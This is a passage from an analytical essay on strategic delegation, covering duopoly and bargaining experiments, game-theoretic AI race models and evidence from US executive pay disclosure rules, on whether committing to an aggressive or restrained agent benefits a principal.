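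Huck and colleagues interpret the extra sales as punishment and connect them with research showing that many people dislike earning less than others and will pay to narrow the gap. Punishment was cheap in this market. By the price formula, if the other firm sells 28 units, a manager who sells 20 instead of 16 lowers his own firm's profit by 16, from 256 to 240, and the other firm's by 112, from 448 to 336. The profit curve is flat near its peak, so an angry rival, like a principal, can deviate from the best reply at little cost.

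Huck and colleagues think a wish to cooperate with each other partly explains why the owners avoided the bonus, especially at the start. But cooperation usually decays in prisoner's dilemma experiments, and here the owners who met a new rival each year and whose managers made four choices a year abandoned the bonus entirely in the last five years, as one would expect if they had learned that it lost them money.

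People can therefore behave as if a contest had strategic complements when in theory it has strategic substitutes. Where the same firms stayed together, a manager with a bonus sold about 5.7 units more than managers did when neither had one, and his rival, who had no bonus, sold about 4.4 units more. The rival therefore added roughly three-quarters of a unit for each extra unit the manager sold, whereas the theory predicts a cut of half a unit. The comparison is rough because the firms that ended up with unequal contracts may have differed from the others, and there were only 24 such cases in that market.

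A counselor who is unsure how the rival will react can still use the sign rule, because only the average reaction matters for a slight change in the agent. Suppose that for each extra unit from the agent, the rival will either retreat by half a unit or add three-quarters of a unit. The average reaction is then a retreat only if the chance of retreat is above 60 percent. Below that, the principal would do better with an agent slightly gentler than herself.

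### Why the experiments disagree

Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues (2016), in *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, found what looks like the opposite. They had 144 students in Castellón, Spain, take part in a similar market for 50 periods. Owners could base a manager's pay on profit combined with revenue, or on profit combined with the firm's lead over its rival's profit, with any weight on profit from 0 to 1. Only 4 to 6 percent of contracts put all the weight on the firm's own profit. Owners chose the contract that rewarded a lead over the rival in 72 percent of cases, with the share rising from below 40 percent in the first period to nearly 90 percent at the end.

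The contracts on offer explain some of the contrast. Huck and colleagues offered two contracts, one of them neutral. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues offered 101 weights for each type of contract, and all were aggressive except a weight of 1, which was neutral. An owner who picked at random would almost always have hired an aggressive manager. No owner could choose a manager gentler than herself, though Potters and Yang's participants could.

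A principal's gain, however, comes from the rival's response, and on that point the two experiments mostly agree. Owners in Castellón chose aggressive contracts, but Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no significant reaction of a manager's output to the terms of the rival's contract. Where both firms rewarded a lead over the rival, the estimate was opposite to the prediction, with managers selling slightly more against a more aggressive rival. Managers also responded only weakly to their own contracts. In that situation, moving a manager from the most aggressive contract to the neutral one lowered his output by about 28 units, while the model implies a drop of 160 if the rival's owner uses the predicted weight. Firms sold about 359 units each instead of 300, and earned 59 percent less than the model predicts for the contracts they had signed.

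Owners may act more as the theory predicts after practice with a predictable agent. Du, Ye and Heywood (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, studied a market with one private owner and one public owner who seeks the general welfare. When a robot played the manager, owners gave sales the weight that theory predicts. With human managers, according to Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' summary of the study, the result depended on earlier training with robots. This fits the view that the other experiments departed from the theory more because of human reactions than because of the owners' reasoning. The learning programs in Kolumbus and Nisan's market retreated as the theory predicts, because they adjusted only to their own firm's earnings and did not seek to retaliate. A counselor can therefore be more confident that a rival will retreat if the rival is known to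 have handed its decisions to such a program than if it is likely to respond as an indignant human would.

Bargaining experiments offer some evidence for using a tough agent, even among people. In *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation*, Yang (2021) studied a player who can pay for an investment but must then accept or refuse the share of the proceeds another player offers. The investor may not invest for fear that the offer won't cover the cost. To prevent this, the investor can hire a delegate whose pay gives it a reason to refuse exploitative offers. The other player can also hire a delegate who has no reason to make such offers. Participants wrote contracts of the predicted types in only about 40 percent of interactions, but when they did, investment was significantly more common and exploitation was rarer.

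In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Huck and colleagues report that Fershtman and Gneezy found proposers earned significantly more when they acted through a delegate. Responders may have been less willing to punish the proposer because a refusal would also have hurt the delegate. An agent can thus shield its principal from retaliation, but only if the rival cares what happens to the agent. It is unclear whether people would spare software in the same way.

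### A race with safe and unsafe moves

The quantity and price contests have few of the features of a technological race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a game that is closer to such a race. Pairs of online participants played companies developing a technology, and in each round both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or each won 50 if they tied.

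Choosing Unsafe also raised a company's risk of a setback in proportion to how often it did so. A company that always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only a company that won or tied could have a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race.

Participants seemed to answer their rivals in kind. Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onward. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. For a participant who had just played Safe and was in an average position in the race, the estimated coefficient was 0.64, or 0.61 after also accounting for the participant's opening move. This means the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

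A participant's position in the race may also have mattered. After two safe moves, participants who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. If that pattern holds, a fast agent also provokes its rival by leaving it behind. But the estimate was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, and barely so, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

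Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory. Before collecting data, they had registered two main predictions: that participants would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that participants' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither, and the researchers then looked for other patterns. In the main analysis, luck alone is unlikely to explain the link with the rival's last move. But in the analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs playing less safely than others throughout, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The researchers also warn against treating the link as causal, because a rival's last move is itself partly a response to the participant's earlier moves.

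Even a firmly established reaction to a past move would be only indirect evidence for the sign rule, which concerns how a rival responds on learning that it faces an agent that will keep behaving in a certain way. A participant who answers one unsafe move with another may be trying to discourage further recklessness. That would be futile against an agent that nobody can call back, so a calculating rival might stop trying. But the managers in Huck and colleagues' study did punish rivals whose contracts were fixed for the year. They may have hoped to influence those rivals' choices within the contracts, or the owners' next choice of contract.

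The payoffs of the race also gave participants little reason to yield. In every round, Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the other company did, and it moved the company an extra half step toward the prize. Participants who yielded to a faster rival would have given up both. A direct test would have one company hand its choices to an agent committed to Unsafe and tell the other company before the first round. Comparing the informed company's choices with those of participants who faced an uncommitted human would measure the reaction the counselor needs to know.

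## Working out the advice in a race that risks a shared disaster

In a race to build a dangerous technology, one racer's carelessness could ruin them all, whereas a business owner whose rival expands earns less but usually keeps her business. The method from the two-firm market still applies, but here going faster raises the chance that nobody collects the prize.

### Two racers

The following race is an illustration, with formulas chosen for simplicity and not estimated from any real contest. Each racer *i* chooses its haste *x*ᵢ, meaning how much safety it gives up for speed, and *S* is the total haste of all racers. Racer *i* comes first with chance *x*ᵢ/*S*, and the prize is worth 1. A disaster that leaves everyone with nothing has chance ρ*S*. If ρ is 0.01, each unit of haste adds one percentage point to the risk. The racer's expected payoff is

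(*x*ᵢ/*S*)(1 − ρ*S*) = *x*ᵢ/*S* − ρ*x*ᵢ

This is the chance of coming first, minus the chance of coming first only for a disaster to destroy the prize. A little more haste changes the payoff at the rate (*S* − *x*ᵢ)/*S*² − ρ, so the racer's best choice is where

(*S* − *x*ᵢ)/*S*² = ρ

When *n* equal racers all follow this rule, each contributes *S*/*n*, and the disaster risk ρ*S* is (*n* − 1)/*n*. With two racers, each chooses a haste of 25, the risk is 1/2, and each expects 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

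An aggressive agent acts as if ρ were smaller than it is. Suppose one of the two principals visibly hands its decisions to an agent that counts the danger at two-thirds of its true size, while its rival decides for itself. The agent chooses a haste of 36, the rival chooses 24, and the risk rises to 60 percent. The principal now comes first 60 percent of the time, but its expected payoff is only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An overcautious agent that chose a haste of 16 would also give it 0.24. The principal does best with an agent exactly like itself, so it gains nothing by choosing a more aggressive one.

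The rival hardly reacts to either agent. An extra unit of haste raises the rival's chance of winning by *x*₁/*S*², where *x*₁ is the haste of the principal's side. This figure is highest when the two sides are equally hasty, and near that point a small change in *x*₁ barely affects how much haste the rival wants to choose. By the sign rule, the principal therefore has nothing to gain from a different agent.

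### Three racers

Adding a third racer changes the advice. If nobody delegates, each racer chooses a haste of about 22, the disaster risk is 2/3, and each has an expected payoff of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

Now let one principal commit alone. Each rival still follows the rule above, which gives it a share 1 − ρ*S* of the total haste. The principal's side has the rest, 1 − 2(1 − ρ*S*) = 2ρ*S* − 1, so the principal expects

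(2ρ*S* − 1)(1 − ρ*S*)

This product is zero when the risk is 1/2 or 1 and highest halfway between, at 3/4. The principal then wins half the time and expects 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, while each rival expects 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. An agent that counts the danger at two-thirds of its full weight produces this result, though the same agent made its principal worse off in the race of two. Here it raises its haste from 22 to 37.5, and each rival lowers its haste from 22 to just under 19.

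If all three delegate, each principal has to choose an agent with the others' agents in mind. An agent that counts the danger at a fraction θ of its true size takes a share 1 − θρ*S* of the total haste. The three shares must add up to 1, so the risk is 2 divided by the sum of the three fractions. Writing *T* for the sum of the two rivals' fractions, a principal that picks θ expects

(*T* − θ)(*T* + θ − 2)/(*T* + θ)²

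At the best θ, a small change in θ makes no difference to this payoff. When all three principals make the same choice, *T* is 2θ and the condition becomes 1/(3θ − 2) = 5/(3θ), which gives θ = 5/6. The risk is then 2/2.5 = 4/5, and each principal has an expected payoff of 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15.

| | Disaster risk | A principal with an aggressive agent expects | A racer without one expects |
|---|---|---|---|
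| Nobody delegates | 67% | – | 1/9 |
| One delegates, to an agent with θ = 2/3 | 75% | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Two delegate, to agents with θ = 5/6 | 75% | 3/32 | 1/16 |
| All three delegate, to agents with θ = 5/6 | 80% | 1/15 | – |

If a principal's two rivals have both delegated, it expects 1/15 if it delegates too and 1/16 if it keeps control. Keeping control would lower the risk of disaster from 80 to 75 percent, but it would also lower the principal's own chance of coming first from a third to a quarter. A loyal counselor would therefore still recommend the agent, as in the two-firm market, and all three principals would end up with less than the 1/9 they started with.

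So far, a disaster has been no worse for a racer than losing. If it instead lowers each racer's payoff by a further 1/2, each acts as if ρ were one and a half times as large, and the risk of disaster with three racers falls to 4/9. But each racer's expected payoff is then −1/27, so all three would prefer that nobody raced. A racer that quit alone would do even worse, with an expected payoff of −1/6, because the other two would still run a 1/3 risk of disaster.

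An aggressive agent is worth more when disaster is worse than losing. A principal that commits alone raises its expected payoff from −1/27 to 1/48, about four times the gain it would make if disaster were no worse than losing. Its rivals also fear the disaster, so they slow down much more than they otherwise would, cutting their haste roughly in half. Shared fear therefore strengthens the case for a reckless agent here, much as it does for Schelling's threats.

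### Leaders and laggards

Real racers are rarely evenly matched. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, the economist Avinash Dixit (1987) found that the favorite commits to more effort than it would otherwise make and the underdog to less. The favorite is the side with a better than even chance of winning when nobody can commit.

In the illustration, suppose one of two racers builds safer systems. Each unit of total haste then adds only two-thirds of a percentage point to the disaster risk if that racer wins, but still a full point if the other wins. The safer racer can therefore hurry more, and it becomes the favorite.

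| | Haste of favorite and underdog | Disaster risk | Favorite expects | Underdog expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 36 and 24 | 48% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Favorite commits | 56 and 19 | 56% | 0.375 | 0.06 |
| Underdog commits | 33 and 17 | 39% | 0.44 | 0.17 |

A loyal counselor to the favorite would recommend an aggressive agent, because an underdog that falls further behind competes less hard. The underdog's counselor would recommend a restrained agent. If the underdog hurried, the race would become closer and the favorite would hurry too, while visible restraint lets the favorite relax. The underdog gains only a little from this restraint, but the favorite gains a lot and the disaster becomes less likely. Restraint may not come naturally to people who are behind. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, participants who had fallen behind tended, if anything, to take more risks.

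Dixit found that in a contest with many players, any one of them gains from committing to extra effort as long as no rival is more likely than not to win. The race of three equals meets this condition because each rival has one chance in three, and so responds to extra haste as an underdog does. The result does not assure a gain for a small company chasing one dominant leader, since the leader may respond by speeding up.

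An experiment by Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, partly supports this. Favorites who moved first put in more effort than the equilibrium without commitment predicts, and underdogs often chose the best response. The two sides' combined effort used up significantly more of the prize's value than it did without commitment. These results support giving way better than the market experiments did, though the contests had no shared disaster and the favorites acted for themselves.

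### When only the winner's precautions count

The illustration assumes that everybody's haste adds to the danger. But formal models of AI races began with the assumption, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), that whether a disaster happens depends only on the winning team's precautions.

Each of *n* teams draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

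Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se* more than losing to another team. But the team also loses ε/*n*, because it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and such a win is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 1/2 with two teams and 2/3 with three, as in the illustration. Halving the enmity *e* reduces the risk to zero with two teams and to 1/3 with three.

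Armstrong and colleagues had all the teams choose at once, but a counselor can use their model to work out what a committed agent would achieve. Suppose there are two teams, with μ and *e* equal to 1. Both choose a safety level of 0.5, and each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If one principal commits to an agent with a safety level of 0.4, the other team lowers its own to about 0.47, and the principal's expected payoff falls to about 0.23. If the principal commits to complete safety, the other team raises its level to about 0.82. The principal then wins only one race in three, but its expected payoff rises to 0.33, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

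A loyal counselor should therefore recommend the most careful agent it can find, even though the starting risk and payoffs are the same as in the illustration with two racers. A team's precautions matter to it only if it wins. When a rival hurries, the rival becomes more likely to win, and the team has less to lose by cutting its own precautions. The team's level of care therefore rises and falls with its rival's.

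In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also give reasons to prefer a careful agent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, a firm that can convincingly commit to slower and safer development leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

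Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identified a critical number of firms. Above it, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has become a losing proposition, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. The school's summary suggests that with few firms, extra resources can improve safety. A counselor who wants to know what a better-funded competitor will do therefore also has to count the other competitors.

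### When the front-runner sets the danger

In two more recent models, the danger depends on how far the most advanced racer has gone. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. As long as either firm is still advancing, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

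When the risk is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh cite remarks by two company heads in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed.

If both firms are rational, know this about each other, and see at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which a firm would stop advancing even if its rival stood still. In one example, a firm level with its rival raises its profit at a rate of 80 percent per unit of progress by moving ahead. The rate of disaster starts at 20 percent and grows by a factor of *e*^0.4, or about 1.5, with each unit. The two rates meet at about 3.5 units. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

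Appointing an agent that never stops would destroy this reassurance. Fudenberg and Koh consider two rational firms that would each prefer to stop right away if the other did, but suspect their rival may be "crazy" and race whatever happens. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in certain disaster. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race until disaster, and if it is high, they seldom race forever. When a principal visibly hands control to an unstoppable agent, the rival knows that the agent will keep racing. The rival cannot end the danger by stopping alone and would only fall behind, so it keeps racing too.

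In the companion model from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs. Strategies can depend only on the current positions of both firms and safety research.

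If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep pace with safety research permanently. Between that cutoff and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint can be equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is still an equilibrium but always racing is not. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In a case Fudenberg and Koh worked through, the hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, firms that start level and keep pace with safety research each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial rate of profit, compared with about 0.34 if they race forever.

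If the firms start level, an agent committed to full speed gains its principal nothing at any of these levels of risk. The danger depends only on the front-runner, so a rival that slowed down would lose profit without becoming any safer. The rival therefore races too, and the principal gets the racing payoff. The principal could have secured at least that much without the agent by choosing to race, so no equilibrium would have given it less. In the middle range, the agent could reduce the principal's payoff from 0.40 to 0.34.

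### Whether racing serves the racer

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a broader case against racing, aimed mainly at governments. They argue that racing fails even if a state's own interest is what counts. They describe racing as basing one's decisions about AI on the goal of reaching AGI first. Supporters of racing fear that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

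The argument covers four versions of the same contest in turn. The payoffs are symmetric, so the table shows only one side's.

| | Both hold back | This side races alone | The rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

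The contest starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to both sides racing because it brings several largely separate dangers, including AI that escapes control, deliberate misuse, preventive war and gradual disempowerment. Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions directly addresses only the loss of control. Reducing the other dangers depends largely on laws and agreements, which take time. Racing also leaves less time for technical work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or use it for safety research, before the next one replaces it.

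They lower the value of racing alone because being slightly ahead may not be enough to dominate anyone. A rival could steal the leading system or sabotage the data centers that run it. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint because states that cooperate can share safety research, check on each other and punish cheating. The contest then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to do so.

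The last step matters most. In the third row, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a loyal counselor with even a slight doubt about the rival would still recommend racing. In the fourth row, racing is better only if the chance that the rival races is above two-thirds. This threshold is only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but the order of their numbers. But it shows that the advice depends on how much cooperation is worth and how likely it is.

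Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the rival's decision isn't fixed, because a side that races convinces others that they must race too. If racing makes the rival certain to race, then by the numbers in the fourth row, racing earns 1, and restraint is better as long as it keeps the rival's chance of racing below 80 percent. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival will race no matter what, a certainty they consider unrealistic.

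In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers a race already under way, in which a player that doesn't deploy its AI first must expect its rival to do so. Write π for the chance that the AI is safe, *V* for its value, *I* for the cost of deploying it and *D* for the harm each side suffers in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first has an expected payoff of π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other has −(1 − π)*D*. The expected harm is the same for both, so it cancels. Deploying first is therefore better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is.

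For example, suppose π is 1/2, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. Deploying first is better than letting the rival do so if *V* exceeds 20, but it brings an expected gain only if *V* exceeds 120. If *V* is 60, the first to deploy expects to lose 30 and the other player expects to lose 50, so each would rather go first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If *D* doubles to 200, the region extends from 20 to 220.

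This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks fear alone will stop the race. But it compares going first with going second, and leaves out the case in which neither side deploys. At a value of 60, two players who both held back would lose nothing. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and a large enough shared danger makes mutual restraint stable. The disagreement with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is therefore mostly about whether a rival can still choose to hold back.

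Even if Tan is right, the principal has no use for an agent that cares less about disaster. The harm *D* plays no part in the decision to go first, so an agent that ignored it would deploy at the same point as the principal. If the principal believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, such an agent would wait longer than the principal. Suppose the principal puts its own chance of success at 1/2 and its rival's at 2/5. With the other numbers unchanged, the principal would deploy at any positive value rather than leave the job to its rival, while an agent indifferent to disaster would wait until the value reached 20.

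The table from *Against racing to AGI* leads to a similar conclusion for a principal choosing an agent. In all four rows, a rival facing an agent committed to racing gets 2 or 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so choosing such an agent would lead to a mutual race. The rival would hold back only if it considered a mutual race worse than defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that catastrophe may be worse than a rival's dominance, but set the possibility aside. If a mutual race were worth −1 in the first row, the rival would hold back and the principal would get 4, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. With the same change in the fourth row, the rival would also hold back, but the principal would get 3, compared with 5 from mutual restraint.

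## Checking that rivals can see the agent and that it cannot be recalled

In the two-firm market and in most of the races, rivals knew what kind of agent they faced and that it would stay in charge. A counselor can't assume either, so it has to ask what the rival will learn about the agent and whether the principal could quietly take the decision back.

### An appointment that nobody sees

Suppose owner 1, in the market where the price is 60 minus total output, gives her manager a bonus of 15 per unit without firm 2 learning of it. Firm 2 expects an ordinary competitor and makes its usual 20 units. The manager makes 27.5, the price falls to 12.50, and owner 1 earns 344. She would have earned 400 with no bonus, and 450 if firm 2 had seen the bonus. The rival's reaction to a hidden agent is zero, so by the sign rule she does best with an agent who wants exactly what she wants.

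In a race that risks a shared disaster, a hidden agent is worse for everyone than a visible one. In the illustration with three racers, visibly appointing an agent that treated the danger as two-thirds of its true size raised one principal's expected payoff from 0.111 to 0.125. If the two rivals don't know about the agent, they don't slow down. The risk of disaster is then 82 percent, compared with 75 percent when the agent is visible, and the principal's expected payoff falls to 0.084.

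The bonus works only if firm 2 would notice its removal, so a correct guess about the bonus isn't enough. Suppose firm 2 correctly guesses that owner 1 is paying a bonus of 15, and cuts its output to 15 units. Owner 1 could then drop the bonus without firm 2 noticing. Her manager would make 22.5 units, and she would earn 506 instead of 450. Firm 2 can foresee this, so it expects no bonus and makes 20 units.

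Katz's general result in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) is that hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of hiring an agent, such as getting him to work and sharing risk with him, and that principal and agent value income and effort in the same way. But Katz added that these conditions typically fail. If a firm's costs swing widely for reasons its manager cannot control, and he dislikes risk, the owner may base his pay on revenue just to protect him from that risk. She has a reason to keep that contract even if no rival ever sees it, so a rival who knows the industry can infer that it exists and expect an aggressive manager.

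Delegation can help even if there is only a modest chance that rivals will observe it. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, described situations in which unobserved delegation is beneficial, and found that the benefit depends partly on the probability that rivals observe it. For example, in the two-firm market, suppose firm 2 has an even chance of learning the bonus before anyone sets output, and manager 1 will know whether it has. Owner 1's best bonus is then about 7, and she earns 436. Because the bonus might leak, she has a reason to pay one. Firm 2 knows this, so it expects the bonus even when nothing leaks. With a one-in-ten chance of a leak, the best bonus is 1.3 and she earns about 409.

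Whether hidden terms can last also depends on the type of contest. In Schelling's table, Row gets 5 if Column plays left and 1 if Column plays right, and Row's agent is there to play top whatever Column does. Suppose Column can see that Row has an agent but not the agent's terms. If Column expects a harsh agent, it plays left, and the agent's harsh response to right is never used. Row loses nothing by keeping that response in the terms, so it has no reason to remove it. In the two-firm market, by contrast, a hidden bonus changes what the manager produces every day and reduces the owner's profit each time.

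*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* restates a general result from earlier research that hidden contracts nobody can renegotiate can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the game the principals would play themselves. Schelling's game has two such outcomes, and Row gets 5 in one and 1 in the other. The two-firm market has only one, with 20 units each. In Schelling's game, a visible contract rules out the worse outcome for Row, but a hidden contract only makes the better one possible. If Column expects a soft agent, Column plays right and Row still gets 1.

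*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Kockesen and Ok, 2004) showed that a principal may delegate for purely strategic reasons even when the contract is completely hidden. The decision to hire can act as a signal. Suppose Row could get 1 by keeping control but visibly pays 2 to hire an agent. Column can infer that Row expects to get 5, and therefore that the agent is harsh.

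### A blurred view

Rivals often have imperfect information about an agent. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight errors in what the rival sees eliminate the advantage of moving first. The payoffs that Huck and Müller (1998) used to test this argument, in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, help explain the reasoning. They are in German marks, with the leader's payoff first.

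| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, it gives way to an aggressive leader and stands firm against a moderate one. The leader therefore chooses aggression and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Suppose the follower receives a report that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will be aggressive, it will dismiss a report of moderation as a mistake and give way. But the leader then does better by being moderate, which earns it 6.40, so the follower's certainty was misplaced. If the follower is certain that the leader will be moderate, it stands firm regardless of the report, and the leader can do no better than be moderate. This second outcome is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, and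 it gives the leader 3.20, the same as if it had not moved first.

The weak point is the assumption that nobody randomizes. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the one with perfect observation when errors are rare. If 1 percent of reports are wrong, the leader in this equilibrium is aggressive 99 percent of the time. A report of moderation is then as likely to be false as true, and the follower who sees one gives way about half the time. The leader's expected payoff is 4.78 marks, or 4.60 if errors rise to 10 percent. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) covered games with several leaders and followers. It found that, except for special payoffs, these games have an outcome close to at least one outcome of the game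 without errors when errors are small.

Huck and Müller ran the game with students in Berlin, who met a new partner in every round. Participants drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether a follower would get a true report.

| | Aggressive leaders in the first round | Aggressive leaders in the last round | Aggressive choices over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
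| 1% errors, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10% errors, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10% errors, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

Noticeable errors made leaders cautious at first, but they learned that aggression still worked. Followers believed the reports, standing firm only 16 of the 212 times they read that the leader was aggressive. A counselor can therefore worry less about small, accidental errors than Bagwell's result suggests. But Huck and Müller cautioned that with more than two options, play might settle somewhere between the two outcomes. The reports in their experiment also came from an urn, so leaders could not forge them. If a principal can forge the report, rivals have no reason to believe it.

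Rivals may also have to spend money or effort to find out about the agent. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if looking takes even a little of either, the leader gets the same payoff as if its move were hidden. A follower who is sure what it will find won't bother to look, so the leader has no reason to keep to its commitment. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are only imperfectly rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) examines contests where the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal, and finds that one equilibrium with randomized choices fully preserves the value of commitment. The practical advice is still to make the agent easy and inexpensive to inspect.

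### Contracts that change in secret

A rival who has seen the contract must also believe that it is still in force. Suppose owner 1 publishes a contract with a bonus of 15 and then privately agrees with her manager to cancel it before anyone sets output. If firm 2 believed the published contract and made 15 units, canceling the bonus would earn the owner an extra 56 to share with the manager, so both would want to cancel it. Firm 2 therefore ignores the published contract and makes 20 units.

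Such a deal is easier to reach when the agent is harsh because of its pay than when it is harsh by temperament. Suppose Column has defiantly played right in Schelling's game, and Row's agent is about to play top. If the agent is harsh only because Row pays it to be, top gives the agent 1 and costs Row 1, for a combined payoff of 0. Bottom would bring Row 1, which the two could share. They would therefore agree to play bottom, and Column plays right because it expects this. But if the agent simply prefers top and is no poorer for Row's loss, Row would have to pay it at least 1 to play bottom. That is all Row would gain, so there would be nothing to share.

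### When American companies had to publish their pay plans

The best field evidence on whether visibility matters comes from a change in American law. Public companies had long reported how much they paid their top executives, but few explained how they set the amounts. In 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, ordered them to disclose the measures and targets behind that pay. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, tested whether companies then began to use pay to influence rivals.

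Companies could have published their pay plans before the new rule, but rivals had little reason to trust those plans. Bloomfield cites work by Morse, Nanda and Seru, who found that firms routinely departed from the plans they had voluntarily disclosed between 1993 and 2003. Under the new rule, a board that departed from its plan had to explain why in public. The rule made contracts easier for rivals to see and harder for boards to change quietly.

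Bloomfield followed 866 companies from 2002 to 2009 and recorded whether each chief executive had any pay tied to revenue. The theory predicts that such pay should spread in industries with strategic substitutes, especially among large firms, whose output affects rivals most. About 15 percent of firms in those industries used it before the rule, and roughly another 10 percent first adopted it in the first year under the rule. More than 15 percent of firms with above-median market shares did so, compared with less than 7 percent of the others. Bloomfield found no similar shift in industries with strategic complements, such as those where firms compete on price.

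The timing helps to rule out coincidence. Companies whose financial year ended in December had to comply for 2006, and most others a year later. Among large firms in industries with strategic substitutes, the use of revenue-based pay rose 10 to 13 percentage points more in 2006 at the companies that had to comply first than at the others. The others caught up in 2007, when their use of it rose about 12 points.

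Firms may also have an innocent reason to tie pay to revenue, which is to protect executives from costs they cannot control. This is the reason behind Katz's exception. If firms had suddenly become more concerned about this, they would probably have changed other parts of the contract too. Bloomfield found no comparable change in the use of earnings or cash-flow targets, or in the share of pay that depended on performance.

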